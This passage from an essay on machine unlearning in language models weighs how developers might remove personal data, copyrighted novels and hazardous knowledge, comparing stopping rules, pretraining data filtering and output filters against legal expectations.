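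Whether removing a person's data is enough depends on her complaint. If she objects that a company used it without her consent, Bogen and colleagues accept that removal may be enough, even if the model can still make guesses about her from other people's data. Removal isn't enough if she objects to what the model tells strangers about her. Bogen and colleagues note that California's regulators treat inferences about a person as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile.

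Retraining a model without a plaintiff's novel also would not settle a copyright case. According to Bogen and colleagues, a developer would be wrong to argue that the novel was not the cause because the new model still produced a similar passage, since quotations and imitations of the novel may remain in the training data. A different output after retraining would not prove that the novel was responsible, because two training runs on identical data can give different outputs.

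In 2024 they doubted that the technology would improve much soon. The 2026 results, particularly on the news articles, are some evidence against that. But most of their argument does not depend on how good the methods are. Even with a better loss function, a developer would still have to decide how much chemistry to remove, and a judge would still have to decide whether two cartoon mice are too similar.

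However, their standard for hazards may be too strict. They argue that unlearning cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse a model's output, but no safeguard can. Developers use their frameworks to assess whether a model gives a novice meaningful extra help. Unlearning could reduce that help even if it cannot prevent every misuse.

### One method with different stopping points

A more modest proposal is to use one family of losses everywhere and change only how strongly to apply it. EvoMU's formulas suggest this could work, since most differ mainly in the retain weight and the length of training. So do the TOFU comparisons, in which several methods' privacy scores went from very poor to good once researchers considered privacy when choosing the settings.

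Each setting would then need its own rule for when to stop:

- For personal data, training would stop when the forget texts look no more familiar to the model than similar unseen texts, much as Jang and colleagues did in 2022.
- For a novel, it would stop when the model recites no more of it than of a comparable book it never read.
- For hazards, it would continue until accuracy is near chance or the loss of general ability becomes unacceptable.

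None of these rules requires a retrained model, which removes the most common practical objection. The remaining difficulty is finding suitable comparison texts. A developer who has trained on most of the public web will find unseen text mainly in material published since then. Recent news differs from old news in its names and events, so a model may predict it less well for reasons unrelated to memorization, and the first rule would then stop unlearning at the wrong point.

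The rules can also interfere with each other when they apply to the same weights. Removing hazardous biology changes the model's loss on every biology text, including a thesis whose loss the developer had matched to that of unseen theses a month earlier. Personal deletion requests keep arriving and each one changes the model again, so removing hazards first and handling the requests afterwards doesn't fully solve the problem.

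### Filtering the data and the answers

The remaining option is to rely less on unlearning. Developers can remove much unwanted material before training, while it is still in documents they can search and delete. The EDPB suggests leaving out certain sources, filtering out irrelevant personal data, replacing names with invented ones, and waiting between collecting data and training on it so that people have time to object.

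The best evidence on removing hazards comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who trained models on filtered data. These models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, far more than models given safeguards only after training. Filtering did not measurably harm unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, as Bogen and colleagues would expect.

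Filtering cannot answer a request that arrives after training, and it misses any document the filter fails to recognize. Finding every document about one private person is much harder than finding papers on virology. But developers train new models regularly, and Bogen and colleagues mention the possibility of collecting deletion requests and periodically retraining without any of the data they cover. Approximate unlearning could then temporarily suppress a person's details until the next model leaves them out. It is unclear whether a regulator would regard that as erasure "without undue delay".

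Output filters can cover some of the gap, for example by blocking a response that contains a long passage from a known novel. But a filter that stops a model from revealing someone's address may have to store the address, so the company would keep the information it was asked to delete. The EDPB also points out that filters like these may do nothing against a person who can extract data directly from the weights.

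Bogen and colleagues suggest that judges and regulators should look for reasonable best efforts, and not punish a company heavily if its model occasionally produces something close to what the company removed. What counts as reasonable would depend on how the developer releases the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can combine all of these measures and later replace the model with a better version. If the weights are open, anyone who downloads the model can leave out the output filter, and copies already downloaded will not change when the developer removes something later.
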